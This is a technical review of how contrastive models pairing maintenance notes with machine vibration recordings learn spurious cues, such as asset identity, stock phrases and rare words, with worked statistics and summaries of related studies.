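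The researchers gave each image its own number, drew the digits across the top of the image and added them to the end of all five captions. The numbers were unrelated to what the images showed, and the rest of each image and caption was unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained model CLIP on these pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. They tested how often each model ranked the right caption or image among its top one, five and ten answers. Adding these percentages for both caption and image retrieval gives a score of up to 600.

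When the test pairs also had matching numbers, both models scored perfectly. Without the numbers, VSE++'s score fell to nearly zero. CLIP did worse than it had before fine-tuning, so training on the numbered pairs had damaged its existing abilities.

A control rules out the possibility that the digits merely spoiled the pictures or captions. CLIP's score did not drop when only the images or only the captions had numbers, and VSE++'s dropped slightly when only the captions had them. Adding the same number to every pair also did no harm. The researchers also drew numbers at random from ranges of different sizes, so several pairs in a batch could share a number. The larger the range, the worse the models did when tested without numbers. Asset codes also repeat because many pairs come from the same asset, so a code may displace only part of what the model would otherwise learn.

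The researchers also tried two repairs. Latent target decoding adds a second loss that requires the model to reconstruct a fixed language model's encoding of the caption from the caption's vector, so the vector has to retain more than the number. Implicit feature modification alters the features the model currently uses to separate true pairs from false ones, which pushes it to find others. All scores in the table come from tests without numbers.

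| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and latent target decoding | With numbers and implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

The scores in the first two columns come from the runs for latent target decoding. The comparison runs for the other repair scored within ten points of these. Both repairs helped CLIP, but only latent target decoding helped the model trained from scratch. Neither restored any score to the level it had without numbers.

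The experiment is consistent with the theorem, which describes the best possible encoders when the number of wrong pairings is unlimited. In that case, encoding any extra shared information lowers the loss. A real batch has a limited number of pairs, and once the digits separate them, the loss can barely decrease further.

### Feature suppression since 2024

Researchers call this effect feature suppression. An easy feature keeps a model from learning others that it would otherwise have learned. *Whence the Voice?* (2026) describes a related case in models that learn from video to locate two sound sources. The source whose sound and image match better at the start dominates training, and the model gets hardly any training signal about the other. A thresholding step in this kind of model is partly responsible, so the effect should be weaker in ordinary contrastive training.

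More data may not solve the problem, even if the captions name the neglected feature. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), Tonmoy trained a model to match sounds with text. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised its accuracy on spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4% but lowered its accuracy on emotions in speech from 34.8% to 21.1%. Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions all named an emotion or a vocal sound, such as laughter, did not improve emotion recognition. The captions also described different scenes, such as ducks nearby or a train, so the model could match clips to captions by scene.

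A set of only 7,442 clips raised the accuracy to 50.8%. In these clips, 91 actors spoke the same twelve sentences in six emotions, so the words did little to distinguish one clip from another. To test whether this explained the improvement, Tonmoy returned to the larger set and simplified its captions until they differed only in emotion. With the audio unchanged, accuracy rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points over three runs, though keyword accuracy fell somewhat. Simply grouping clips from similar scenes into the same batch did not have this effect.

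This matches the last row of the roller table. If codes and resonances already separate the pairs, the model may learn nothing about damage from more notes that say "outer-ring damage". Drawing each batch from a single asset would make the code useless. But that requires many notes with different diagnoses for the same asset, and the Swedish paper mills had only 319 usable notes across all their assets. It would also leave other cues, such as the season or the analyst.

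A repair published in October 2026 changes the loss instead. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, count a feature as suppressed if no weighted sum of the numbers in the model's vector reproduces it exactly. This is a strict standard, since the information may still be in the vector in a more complicated form. Their method maximises a regularised version of

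$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W^{-1}\Sigma_B)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ measures the variation between two altered copies of the same image and $\Sigma_B$ the variation between different images. The trace adds up the separation in every direction, which gives credit to weaker features as well as the dominant one. It beat other methods that train without labels, both in simulations and in diagnosing a rare leukaemia from images of blood cells, where the final test covered 24 patients.

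The method has not been applied to text and sensor pairs, and it would solve only part of the problem. A roller's resonance also distinguishes recordings, so a loss that preserves more features will preserve the resonance too. The model might then recognise both the damage and the roller, but it could still rank notes by roller.

The same limit applies to a method from industrial fault diagnosis. In *Adversarial Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Robust Industrial Fault Diagnosis*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that contrastive training on one type of data learns superficial features that fail when working conditions change. They therefore match each signal with its spectrogram, an image of its frequencies over time. Their method outperformed nine others on two machine datasets. But they compute the spectrogram from the signal, so both contain the machine's resonance. The training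 discourages features that reveal whether a vector came from the signal or the spectrogram, but not features that reveal which machine it came from.

### How much identity a sensor signal contains

An asset code is useful to a model only if the recording also identifies the asset. Fault classifiers, which learn from labels rather than notes, provide evidence that recordings often do. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) trained networks on bearing vibration and tested each one, without retraining, on different sets of recordings. Earlier studies had changed the training data along with the test data, so a lower score could have resulted simply from training on fewer bearings.

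Their score is the chance that the network ranks a random recording with a given fault above a random one without it, averaged over fault types. Guessing gives 50%. The results below are for networks that took the raw vibration signal as input.

| Dataset | Test on unseen bearings only | Test includes training bearings under new conditions | Test on later parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
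| Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) | 63.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paderborn University | 54.3% | 86.9% | 98.6% |
| University of Ottawa | 87.3% | 90.2% | 99.9% |

For CWRU, the most widely used of these datasets, the network was trained on recordings of one bearing per fault type at a single motor load. It identified those bearings' faults perfectly at three other loads but did little better than chance on other bearings. All the bearings ran on the same test bench, so the signature must come from the bearing, its particular defect or how it was mounted, not from the building or the motor.

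Identity may not account for the whole gap, because the unseen CWRU bearings also had defects of a different size, which could make their faults harder to recognise. The researchers therefore examined one network and found that its most heavily weighted features responded similarly to every recording of the same bearing, but inconsistently to other bearings with the same fault. This network still scored 94.8% for inner-ring damage on unseen bearings, compared with 53.9% for outer-ring damage, so some of what it had learned did transfer.

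The gap was smallest for the Ottawa data, where only part of the test set in the middle column came from training bearings. Each Ottawa bearing also appears both healthy and damaged, so recognising the bearing is not enough to tell whether it has a fault. This suggests that maintenance data will be less misleading when they include notes and recordings of the same asset in several conditions.

Vieira and colleagues also built a toy model with 48 bearings. It has three fault features, each with a strength of 1.5, and one identity feature per bearing, with a strength of 8. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the three fault features reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{3}$, and the best threshold is 0.75, so an ideal classifier that ignores identity is right with probability $\Phi(0.75\sqrt{3})$, or about 90.3%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.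 A logistic regression exceeded this limit when the researchers tested it on bearings from the training data. It also beat a small decision tree on that test, but the tree did better on new bearings once there were at least four bearings in training, so a leaky test can lead an engineer to choose the worse model.

The problem was known before 2025. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, cite a 2022 study by Hendriks and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 95% to 53% when the test bearings had different defect sizes from the training bearings. They also point out that CWRU has only one pair of healthy bearings, so splitting the healthy recordings by load puts the same bearings in both the training and test sets. Yet of 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues checked, eight split the recordings at random,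 nine split them by operating condition and one did not explain its split. All reported scores above 94%, and most were above 99%.

Cameras leave similar signatures in photographs, and there is direct evidence about them from contrastive training with text. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), by Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, examined about 40 million captioned web images that came with camera data and found that the subject of the caption was correlated with the camera settings. Photographs of football, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. A model can therefore use traces of the camera to help match an image with its caption, even though the caption does not mention a camera.

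The researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million images, with weak, natural and strong correlations between subject and camera, and trained a model on each with CLIP's loss. They then gave each model a photograph and had it search for another of the same subject, taken with a different type of camera. The stronger the correlation in training, the more the result depended on which cameras had taken the incorrect candidate images. It was less clear whether models trained on stronger correlations were also better at identifying camera settings. The first finding is more relevant, because a model can encode an identity cue without relying on it.

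Two methods reduced this sensitivity. The first, which the researchers tested on a classifier trained with labels, was to blur training images, alter their colours and turn some of them grey. The second adds a small layer to a finished model and trains it to change the model's vectors so that a classifier can no longer tell how an image was compressed. Although this layer learned only from compression settings, it also made the models less sensitive to camera type, and they recognised subjects as well as before or slightly better.

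An engineer could train such a layer with asset names instead, which needs no fault labels, but the layer may remove too much. If all the inner-ring damage in the log occurred on one roller, a layer that hides the roller's identity will tend to hide the damage too. Filtering the vibration, the closest equivalent to blurring an image, could also remove the faint knocks of early damage along with the resonance.

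### New machines and changed sensors

When the plant installs a thirty-third roller, a model that has learned only to match codes with resonances has no basis for matching the new roller's notes to its signal, because neither the code R33 nor the roller's resonance was in the training data. If that resonance happens to resemble R9's, the model will rank R9's notes first, whatever the condition of the new bearing. The accuracy of Zou and colleagues' bearing model collapsed on an unfamiliar machine, which shows how large such a drop can be, although new machines differ from old ones in more than their identity cues.

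A changed sensor can cause the same failure on a machine that the model has handled well for years. If a fitter moves R14's sensor to the other side of the housing, where a different resonance dominates, the recordings may resemble R9's. The model would then respond to a knocking bearing on R14 with an old note about R9's broken cable. Stojnić and colleagues produced a comparable failure with labelled images by compressing each class differently. As they strengthened the link between class and compression, their classifier did better on test images with the same link. Once the link was strong, strengthening it further also made the classifier do worse on the original images.

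A bearing replacement can be harder to notice if the sensor is left alone. R14's frame resonates as before, so the model keeps matching R14's recordings with R14's notes and scores well on any test that counts those matches as correct. But the notes it returns describe outer-ring damage in the old bearing.

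## Jargon and stock phrases that predict the signal

Ordinary wording, like asset codes, can reveal where a note comes from. An engineer can find and delete the codes, but the wording is harder to remove because it is mixed in with the words that describe the fault. A phrase-level artefact is a word or stock phrase that predicts the signal because of how people write notes rather than what it means. For instance, the gearbox's analyst in the earlier example adds "check at next stop" to most notes.

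In 2021, Löwenmark and colleagues typed five queries into a model they had trained on the Swedish mill data. One query was "DC FS", which stands for "drying group free side" and names a place on the machine, not a fault. The model returned spectra with the high-frequency peaks of a damaged bearing. Analysts at the mill often use the phrase when they report bearing damage or order a new bearing, so the model had learned to associate the place with the fault. The researchers counted the answer as correct, but someone looking for a broken cable on the free side would get the same spectra.

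### Writers, forms and stages of work

People pick up phrases from colleagues and reuse their own old notes, so a phrase can spread through one site or shift and be unknown at the next. Software also adds its own wording. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes work orders from a rice-processing plant where the description field holds only 40 characters, so technicians shorten a bearing change on an elevator to "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng". They must also choose a work type, and they tag some bearing and belt replacements "Preventive" and similar jobs "Corrective".

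Raj generated 400 artificial work orders with the same faults and had a language model read 399 of them. The model took the work type "Preventive" literally and often classed worn-out parts as planned work. It named the type of failure correctly in 55.4% of cases, compared with 88.9% for hand-written rules. When Raj let the model's classifications override the rules, 99 failures disappeared from the record, and accuracy on 28 questions about the likely cause of a recurring fault fell from 82.1% to 75.0%. The rules had an advantage because Raj wrote their vocabulary alongside the program that generated the orders, but the language model's mistake doesn't depend on that advantage. A model trained on signals could make the same mistake if the note includes the work type.

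Wording also changes as a fault develops and is repaired. The 2021 mill study follows one damaged bearing in a drying cylinder. Four months after the first sign of damage, the spectrum had small peaks, and an analyst wrote that the BPFO level was low. At ten months the peaks were higher, and the note ended "WO written on BPFO", where WO means work order. At twelve months the peaks were gone, and the note recorded a new bearing and "levels of BPFO low again".

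"WO written" (work order written) predicts high peaks in this series because the analysts order a bearing once the damage is advanced. The phrase describes paperwork, so if the mill started ordering bearings earlier, the same words would appear with weaker peaks.

### Six groups of notes from the paper mills

Löwenmark and colleagues (2023) replaced some technical terms in the mill notes with plain descriptions, encoded the notes with a Swedish language model, and sorted the encoded notes into six groups using k-means, a standard clustering method. The table lists the most common technical words in each group, and its last two columns interpret those words.

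| Most common words | Faulty part | Stage of work |
|---|---|---|
| WO, cable replacement, written, replaced cable | Cable | Ordered or done |
| WO written, bearing replacement, DS, FS | Bearing | Ordered |
| BPFO, levels, play, watch, low | Bearing | Under observation |
| The sensor, next stop, shall be replaced | Sensor | Planned |
| Replaced the sensor, new | Sensor | Done |
| Replaced bearing | Bearing | Done |

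"Sensor shall be replaced" and "replaced the sensor" fell into separate groups, although both concern a faulty sensor. Notes about bearings split mainly by whether the analyst was watching the damage, had ordered a new part or had recorded its installation. Different bearing faults, such as outer-ring damage and looseness ("play" in the analysts' notes), stayed mixed. With only six groups, planned and finished cable replacements fell into one, so the split depends partly on the number of groups. But for most of these notes, the language model's encoding reflected the stage of the work at least as strongly as the type of fault.

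The researchers trained a classifier to predict a note's group from sets of 50 vibration recordings, all made before the note. It confused the three cable and sensor groups with one another, and did the same with the three bearing groups. When they merged the six groups into two, cable or sensor faults and bearing faults, the classifier reached an F1 score of 92.6% (F1 combines the rates of missed and false detections). That score is probably too optimistic for new machines, because the training and test sets contained the same machines. The training recordings came from five days to one day before each note, and the test recordings from the last day.

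No one merges the groups for a contrastive model. Suppose a batch contains the notes "sensor shall be replaced" and "replaced the sensor", each paired with a recording of a failing sensor. The loss rewards the model for telling the two recordings apart, and if the fault looks the same in both, it has to use something else, such as the resonance of each machine. The softened targets of the 2021 study only partly reduce this pressure. They average the similarity of the notes with that of the recordings, so two similar recordings count as a partial match even when their notes differ, but the match is weaker than if the notes were also encoded alike.

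### Testing phrases against metadata

A statistic from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, can help find such phrases. They designed it for text datasets in which every example has a label. Suppose a word occurs in $n$ examples. Let $\hat p$ be the share of those examples with a given label, and $p_0$ the share expected if the word had no link to the label. Then

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

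The denominator is the standard deviation that $\hat p$ would have by chance, so $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the observed share and the expected one.

Their main example was SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The three labels are equally common, so $p_0$ is 1/3. With 28,000 words to test, many would pass an ordinary 1% test by luck, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests. A word that occurs 100 times must then have the same label about 57% of the time to count as an artefact, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. This means the test catches very common words that lean slightly toward one label, such as "for" and "to". A ranking by pointwise mutual information (PMI) misses these and can put a word that occurs only once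 at the top.

Even weak correlations between words and labels affect models. For each label, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word on its own to a model trained on SNLI. The model assigned the label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-$z$ words than for the low-$z$ words, depending on the label. For a model trained on a similar dataset with about a hundredth as many examples, the difference was 2.2 points. The researchers acknowledge that single words are an unnatural input, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

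Maintenance notes have no fault labels, but any metadata column can serve as the label in the formula. The mills' notes suit this because the database that Löwenmark and colleagues built in 2025 keeps each note's date and author. Among the notes that contain a given phrase, $\hat p$ is then the share that come from one asset, author, shift or site, and $p_0$ is that group's share of all notes.

Suppose two sites have written equally many notes, and a phrase occurs in 100 of them, 70 from the first site. Then

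$$z=\frac{0.70-0.50}{\sqrt{0.50\times0.50/100}}=\frac{0.20}{0.05}=4.0$$

A $z$ of 4.0 would be strong evidence of a link for a single phrase chosen in advance, since a 1% test requires only about 2.6. But an engineer who tests 2,000 phrases needs a $z$ of roughly 4.6 at the corrected 1% level, so this phrase falls short. The 4.6 threshold allows for an excess at either site. Gardner and colleagues test for an excess in one direction only, which would require about 4.4, still more than 4.0. The phrase would pass the stricter threshold if it occurred in about 130 notes with the same 70% share. It could still reflect a real link, because the correction reduces false alarms but also makes the test miss some real links.

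Testing every phrase against many groups raises the threshold again. With 2,000 phrases and 40 assets, there are 80,000 tests and the threshold is about 5.3. The formula also becomes unreliable when a phrase is rare or a group is small, so an exact binomial calculation is safer in those cases.

Groups are seldom the same size. Fang, Do and colleagues (2023), in *CKBP v2*, used the statistic to check about 5,000 everyday statements that experts had rated as plausible or implausible. Only about a fifth were plausible, so they set $p_0$ to each label's share of the data. They ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times and found 83 artefacts among 3,852 words. Sites need the same adjustment. If the first site wrote 60% of all notes, 70 notes out of 100 would give a $z$ of only 2.0, and if it wrote 70%, $z$ would be zero.

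The count $n$ has to be the number of notes, not the number of training pairs. Each note from the mills is paired with about 121 recordings. If a phrase occurs in ten notes and seven come from one of two equally common sites, $z$ is 1.3, which is unremarkable. Counting pairs would multiply $n$ by 121 and inflate $z$ by a factor of 11, to 13.9. Copied notes and repeated notes about one slowly failing bearing also inflate $z$, so it is better to count each fault once where the records allow it.

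Gathering more notes from the same people doesn't weaken a phrase's link to a site. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of biased writing. Applied to two sites, it assumes that a phrase would suit equally many notes at both, but that writers at the second site leave it out with probability $r$. The first site's share of the notes with the phrase is then

$$\hat p \approx \frac{1}{2-r}$$

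A share of 70% corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.57, regardless of the number of notes, $n$. More notes only make the estimate more precise and raise $z$. More writers can weaken the correlation if their habits differ, but not if they all follow the same form or instructions.

### What a high score means

A high $z$ shows that a phrase is linked to a site or a writer, but not that the phrase is a spurious guide to the fault. In the earlier example, the gearbox and the roller each have 100 notes. "Check at next stop" occurs in 80 notes about the gearbox and 20 about the roller, so its $z$ is 6.0. "BPFO" occurs in 50 notes about each, because the two machines have the same number of damaged bearings, so its $z$ is zero. So far, the test separates the two terms well.

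Now suppose the gearbox's bearing is damaged in 80 of its 100 pairs and the roller's in only 20. "BPFO" will then occur in 68 notes about the gearbox and 32 about the roller, and its $z$ will rise to 3.6, although nobody's writing habits have changed. With a few more notes it would pass the threshold, and an engineer who deleted every flagged phrase would delete the name of the fault.

The test therefore only produces candidates. The next step is to check whether a flagged phrase still predicts the signal among notes about the same asset. The last column of the earlier table shows that "BPFO" still does, while "check at next stop" does not. This check needs no fault labels either, but it works only if the phrase appears in some but not all of the asset's notes. It also doesn't settle cases like "WO written", which predicts high peaks even within one bearing's history.

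### Whether any single word should be informative

Gardner and colleagues start from the much stronger premise that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but it can be negated or sarcastic, so a competent reader looks at the rest of the sentence. The researchers' premise is about what a dataset must be like to test understanding, and they accept that a system meant only to sort reviews would do well to use the word.

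Eisenstein objects that this treats very different correlations alike. In the earlier example of reviewers who like pizza, "amazing" predicts a good review just as "pizza" does. But it is much easier to imagine a reviewer who dislikes pizza than one who uses "amazing" as a criticism. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, all words are uninformative only if likes and dislikes are balanced across foods and if negated and plain sentences are equally common in good and bad reviews. Real text will almost never meet these conditions. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation between a word and a label is necessary but not sufficient for the word to be a spurious cue.

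Joshi and colleagues add that models misuse a word like "not" by ignoring the words around it, and that how often this happens is hard to measure. A tester has to put the word, or another suspicious feature, into contexts where the right answer differs, and the result depends on which contexts the tester chooses. They tested one model on pairs of sentences that shared most of their words, but where the second sentence did not follow from the first. The model was right on 93.6% of pairs from a standard dataset and 56.2% of pairs built so that the answer depended more on grammar.

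Removing the correlations from the data is also difficult. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place and too much discards meaningful information.

The objection is convincing for maintenance notes. Engineers use the term BPFO to identify a fault in one word, and a log would be useless if the term had no link to the vibration. But Gardner and colleagues are still right that context matters. All three notes about the drying cylinder mention BPFO, including the one written after the repair, when the peaks had gone. A model that linked the term to peaks regardless of the other words would wrongly predict peaks for that note.

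Using metadata as the label avoids most of this dispute. Few people would argue that the words for a fault should depend on who is on shift, so it is reasonable to expect no link and to investigate any that appears. The main exception is when fault rates differ, as with the gearbox and the roller.

### Patterns of grammar

An artefact can be a grammatical pattern as well as a particular word. One site may write "bearing replaced, levels low" and another "we have changed the bearing and the levels look fine". If an engineer replaced every word specific to one site, the order of nouns, verbs and adjectives would still distinguish the sites almost as well.

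In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models pick up such patterns. They took pairs of linked names from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a book and its genre, and gave each kind of link its own sentence template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording neutral, similar to "X is associated with Y", so it would not reveal the kind of link. They then trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 such sentences and had them supply the second name.

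Each test sentence used either the template the model had seen with that kind of link or a template from another kind. The researchers also varied the words. The table shows the share of correct answers for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and the largest (13 billion). The examples show each change on a simpler question.

| Words in the prompt | Example | 1B, usual template | 1B, other template | 13B, usual template | 13B, other template |
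|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Where is Paris located? | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Opposites | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with new grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

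With the usual template, the models gave the expected answer about nine times in ten, even when replacing words with their opposites had made the sentence wrong or meaningless. With a template from another kind of link, accuracy fell by about half, although the sentence still had a suitable neutral meaning. The larger model was no less sensitive to the change of template. The words also mattered, because filling the usual template with random ones lowered accuracy to between 13% and 24%.

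The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on grammar, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary data. Because the wording was neutral, only the template and the first name indicated which kind of answer was expected, so learning the template helped the model predict the answers in the training data.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models. When the models classified short messages as positive, negative or neutral, GPT-4o's accuracy on prompts with synonyms fell from 69% with familiar templates to 36% with others, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2's fell from 85% to 48%. This evidence is weaker, partly because the researchers counted a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, which by itself produces part of the gap. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had been trained on these templates, and they did not test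 reasoning models.

The $z$-statistic also works for grammar. Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive of a domain if it is much more frequent there than in the data as a whole. By Bayes' rule, this means the domain's share of sentences with the template exceeds its share of all sentences, or $\hat p > p_0$. An engineer could convert each note into a sequence of parts of speech and test whether the common sequences are associated with site or author. The software that identifies parts of speech is likely to be the weak point, because it has to handle notes like "BPFO Env low".

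### When the vocabulary changes

A model that relies on a stock phrase can fail as soon as people write differently. Suppose a new analyst takes over the gearbox and describes outer-ring damage as "outer ring pitted, check at next stop". If the model has learned to link "check at next stop" to the gearbox's hum, it will return gearbox recordings with and without knocks, and "pitted" will have little effect on the ranking. If the previous analyst moves to the roller and keeps using the phrase, the model will return gearbox recordings for queries about the roller.

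New faults cause a related problem. In Raj's artificial data, a blocked breather makes a conveyor gearbox start leaking oil in the tenth month. The system's vocabulary has no term for that kind of failure, so its rules could not match it to a known fault, and the system flagged all seven cases for an engineer to review. A contrastive model would not flag the missing term, because some recording is always the closest to the new note.

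Workers also use different words for the same thing. Zhukova, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Learning Using Graph Embeddings for Domain Adaptation of Language Models*, worked with German shift logs from chemical and pharmaceutical plants, whose entries average between 8 and 21 words. One worker writes "Lömi" and another "Lösungsmittel", and both mean solvent. A general language model is unlikely to match the two. The researchers built a graph that links each entry to the equipment it mentions and each piece of equipment to the larger unit it belongs to, then trained the text encoder to give similar vectors to entries that are close in the graph.

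On 205 search queries from seven plants, the best version had an average ranking score of 63.8, compared with 61.3 for the same encoder without the graph data and 62.8 for the best general-purpose encoder. The gain is modest, and the method has a drawback for pairing text with signals, because it moves notes closer together when they mention the same equipment. It could teach a model that "pitted" and "BPFO" mean the same thing on roller R14, but it would also move both terms closer to R14's notes about a broken cable.

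## Rare terms that co-occur with a signal by chance

A word that occurs only twice in a log can predict the signal by luck, whereas a stock phrase such as "check at next stop" predicts it because an analyst keeps using it. Maintenance logs contain many rare words, such as part numbers, supplier names and misspellings. Contrastive training estimates pointwise mutual information (PMI), which tends to be highest for these words.

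### Why the best similarity is PMI plus a constant

The earlier derivation of PMI used the loss for one direction of matching, in which the model picks a note for each recording. The symmetric InfoNCE loss averages this with the loss for the other direction, in which the model picks a recording for each note. *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (Zhang, Wada and colleagues, 2023) proves that the similarity that minimises this symmetric loss is PMI plus a constant. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) applies the result to models trained on text and images.

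Let $x$ be a recording, $y$ a note and $g(x,y)$ the model's similarity for the two, already divided by the temperature. As the batch grows, the loss approaches the following, apart from a constant:

$$L(g)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln\frac{e^{g(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'}e^{g(x,y')}}\right]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln\frac{e^{g(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{x'}e^{g(x',y)}}\right]$$

The outer averages run over true pairs, while $y'$ and $x'$ stand for random notes and recordings. The first half is the loss from the earlier derivation, so it is lowest when $e^{g(x,y)}$ is proportional to $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$. The factor can differ from one recording to the next, because multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number leaves it unchanged. Taking logarithms gives

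$$g(x,y)=\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the recording. The same steps for the second half give PMI plus some $b(y)$ that depends only on the note. A similarity that minimises both halves has to satisfy both equations, so $a(x)=b(y)$ for every recording and every note, which is possible only if both equal the same constant. At this optimum, the loss equals minus the mutual information, which is the PMI averaged over all true pairs.

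The second direction matters because a model trained only on the first could add 5 to all the similarities of one recording without changing which note it ranks first for that recording. The recording would then rank too high in the results for every note.

PMI is also the optimum for an older loss that sorts single pairs into true and false, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows.

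Real encoders only approximate this optimum. Uesaka and colleagues explain that training may settle on a poorer solution, and that the product of two vectors of fixed length cannot reproduce every possible pattern of PMI. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) argues that learned vectors do not capture PMI at all. It points out that closer estimates of mutual information do not seem to improve the vectors, and that some methods with no obvious relation to PMI outperform InfoNCE.

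Even so, PMI in the training data can predict a model's mistakes. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) calculated the PMI of word pairs in 400 million image captions and generated pictures that each showed the two things named by a pair. They had a CLIP model trained on those captions name one of the two. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, and across the range the correlation between accuracy and PMI was 0.97. A larger model narrowed the gap only slightly. This evidence is indirect because Qu and Xie measured co-occurrence between words in captions, not between words and visual features.

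### How small counts inflate PMI

The proof uses the true probabilities, but a model trains on a finite set of pairs. If a log has 10,000 pairs and no note or recording occurs twice, the PMI is ln 10,000, or 9.2, for every true pair and minus infinity for every other pairing. A model that reached this optimum would have memorised the log. Networks usually don't reach it because they build a note's vector from words that other notes share, and a recording's vector from features that other recordings share. What they learn is therefore affected by how often a word and a feature occur together.

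Suppose that a word occurs in $n_w$ of $N$ pairs, that $n_k$ of the recordings belong to a group with some common feature, and that $n_{wk}$ pairs have both. The estimated PMI is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PMI}}=\ln\frac{n_{wk}\,N}{n_w\,n_k}$$

which is the logarithm of the observed count divided by the count expected if the word and the group were unrelated. For a rare word, the expected count is far below one. The observed count has to be a whole number, so a single coincidence already makes the ratio large. *Beneath (or beyond) the surface* (2020), a study of recurring chord patterns in music, reports the same problem: even one co-occurrence can produce a fairly high score.

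In a hypothetical log of 10,000 recordings, each paired with its own note, a clustering program has sorted the recordings into 100 groups of 100 similar recordings. A supplier's name occurs in two notes, and both of their recordings are in the same group. The count expected by chance is 2 × 100/10,000, or 0.02, so the PMI is ln(2/0.02) = ln 100, or 4.6.

The term BPFO occurs in 400 notes. Knocks are present in 500 of the 10,000 recordings, and 200 of the BPFO notes belong to those recordings. The count expected by chance is 20, so the PMI is ln(200/20) = ln 10, or 2.3. The evidence for this link is very strong, yet its PMI is half that of the supplier's name.

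The log may contain many such coincidences. If a word occurs exactly twice, there is about a 1 in 100 chance that both occurrences fall in the same group. Among 3,000 such words, about 30 will land entirely in one group by chance. The other 2,970 or so also have inflated scores, because a word split between two groups has a PMI of ln(1/0.02), or 3.9, with each of them. So all 3,000 words have a higher PMI with some group than BPFO has with knocks.

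A word's influence on training depends on how often it occurs as well as on its PMI, because the loss averages over all pairs. BPFO and knocks occur together in 2% of pairs, which contributes 0.02 × 2.3, or 0.046, to the average PMI. A word split between two groups contributes only 0.0002 × 3.9, or about 0.0008. But about 60 such words together contribute as much as BPFO, and this log has 3,000 of them. An encoder with enough capacity to learn them one by one can therefore lower its training loss considerably without learning anything about bearings.

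In the mill data, a word that occurs in only one note looks common because the note is repeated across about 121 training pairs.

### How few examples a network needs

Yang and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments taught image classifiers a pattern with one to three altered images among 50,000 or more, used three standard image collections and seven patterns, including small marks in one corner and random noise over the whole image. To measure how strongly a network had linked a pattern to the class they chose, they defined a spurious score. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network gives class $c$ for image $x$, and let $x^{+}$ be the same image with the pattern added. The score is the share of test images for which

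$$f_c(x^{+})-f_c(x)>\varepsilon$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to one divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, an image counts if the pattern raises the probability of the chosen class by more than ten percentage points.

The result for one to three examples holds for the strongest noise pattern, which covers the whole image. Networks needed more examples to learn small marks. Simple fully connected networks could learn one with fewer than 100 examples, while the deeper image networks hardly learned it at all. Across the seven patterns, the score rose with how much the pattern changed the image, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. Networks with more parameters were not always more susceptible.

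The researchers also tested real photographs of objects, sorted by context, such as grass, water or dim light. They removed every training image with one context, then put back a few that all showed the same class of object. If the only dim photographs in training show one class, a network may assign other dim photographs to that class. Putting back ten photographs had a statistically significant effect in five of nine trials. This result is more relevant to maintenance logs than the results with noise patterns, because nobody designed the contexts to be easy to learn.

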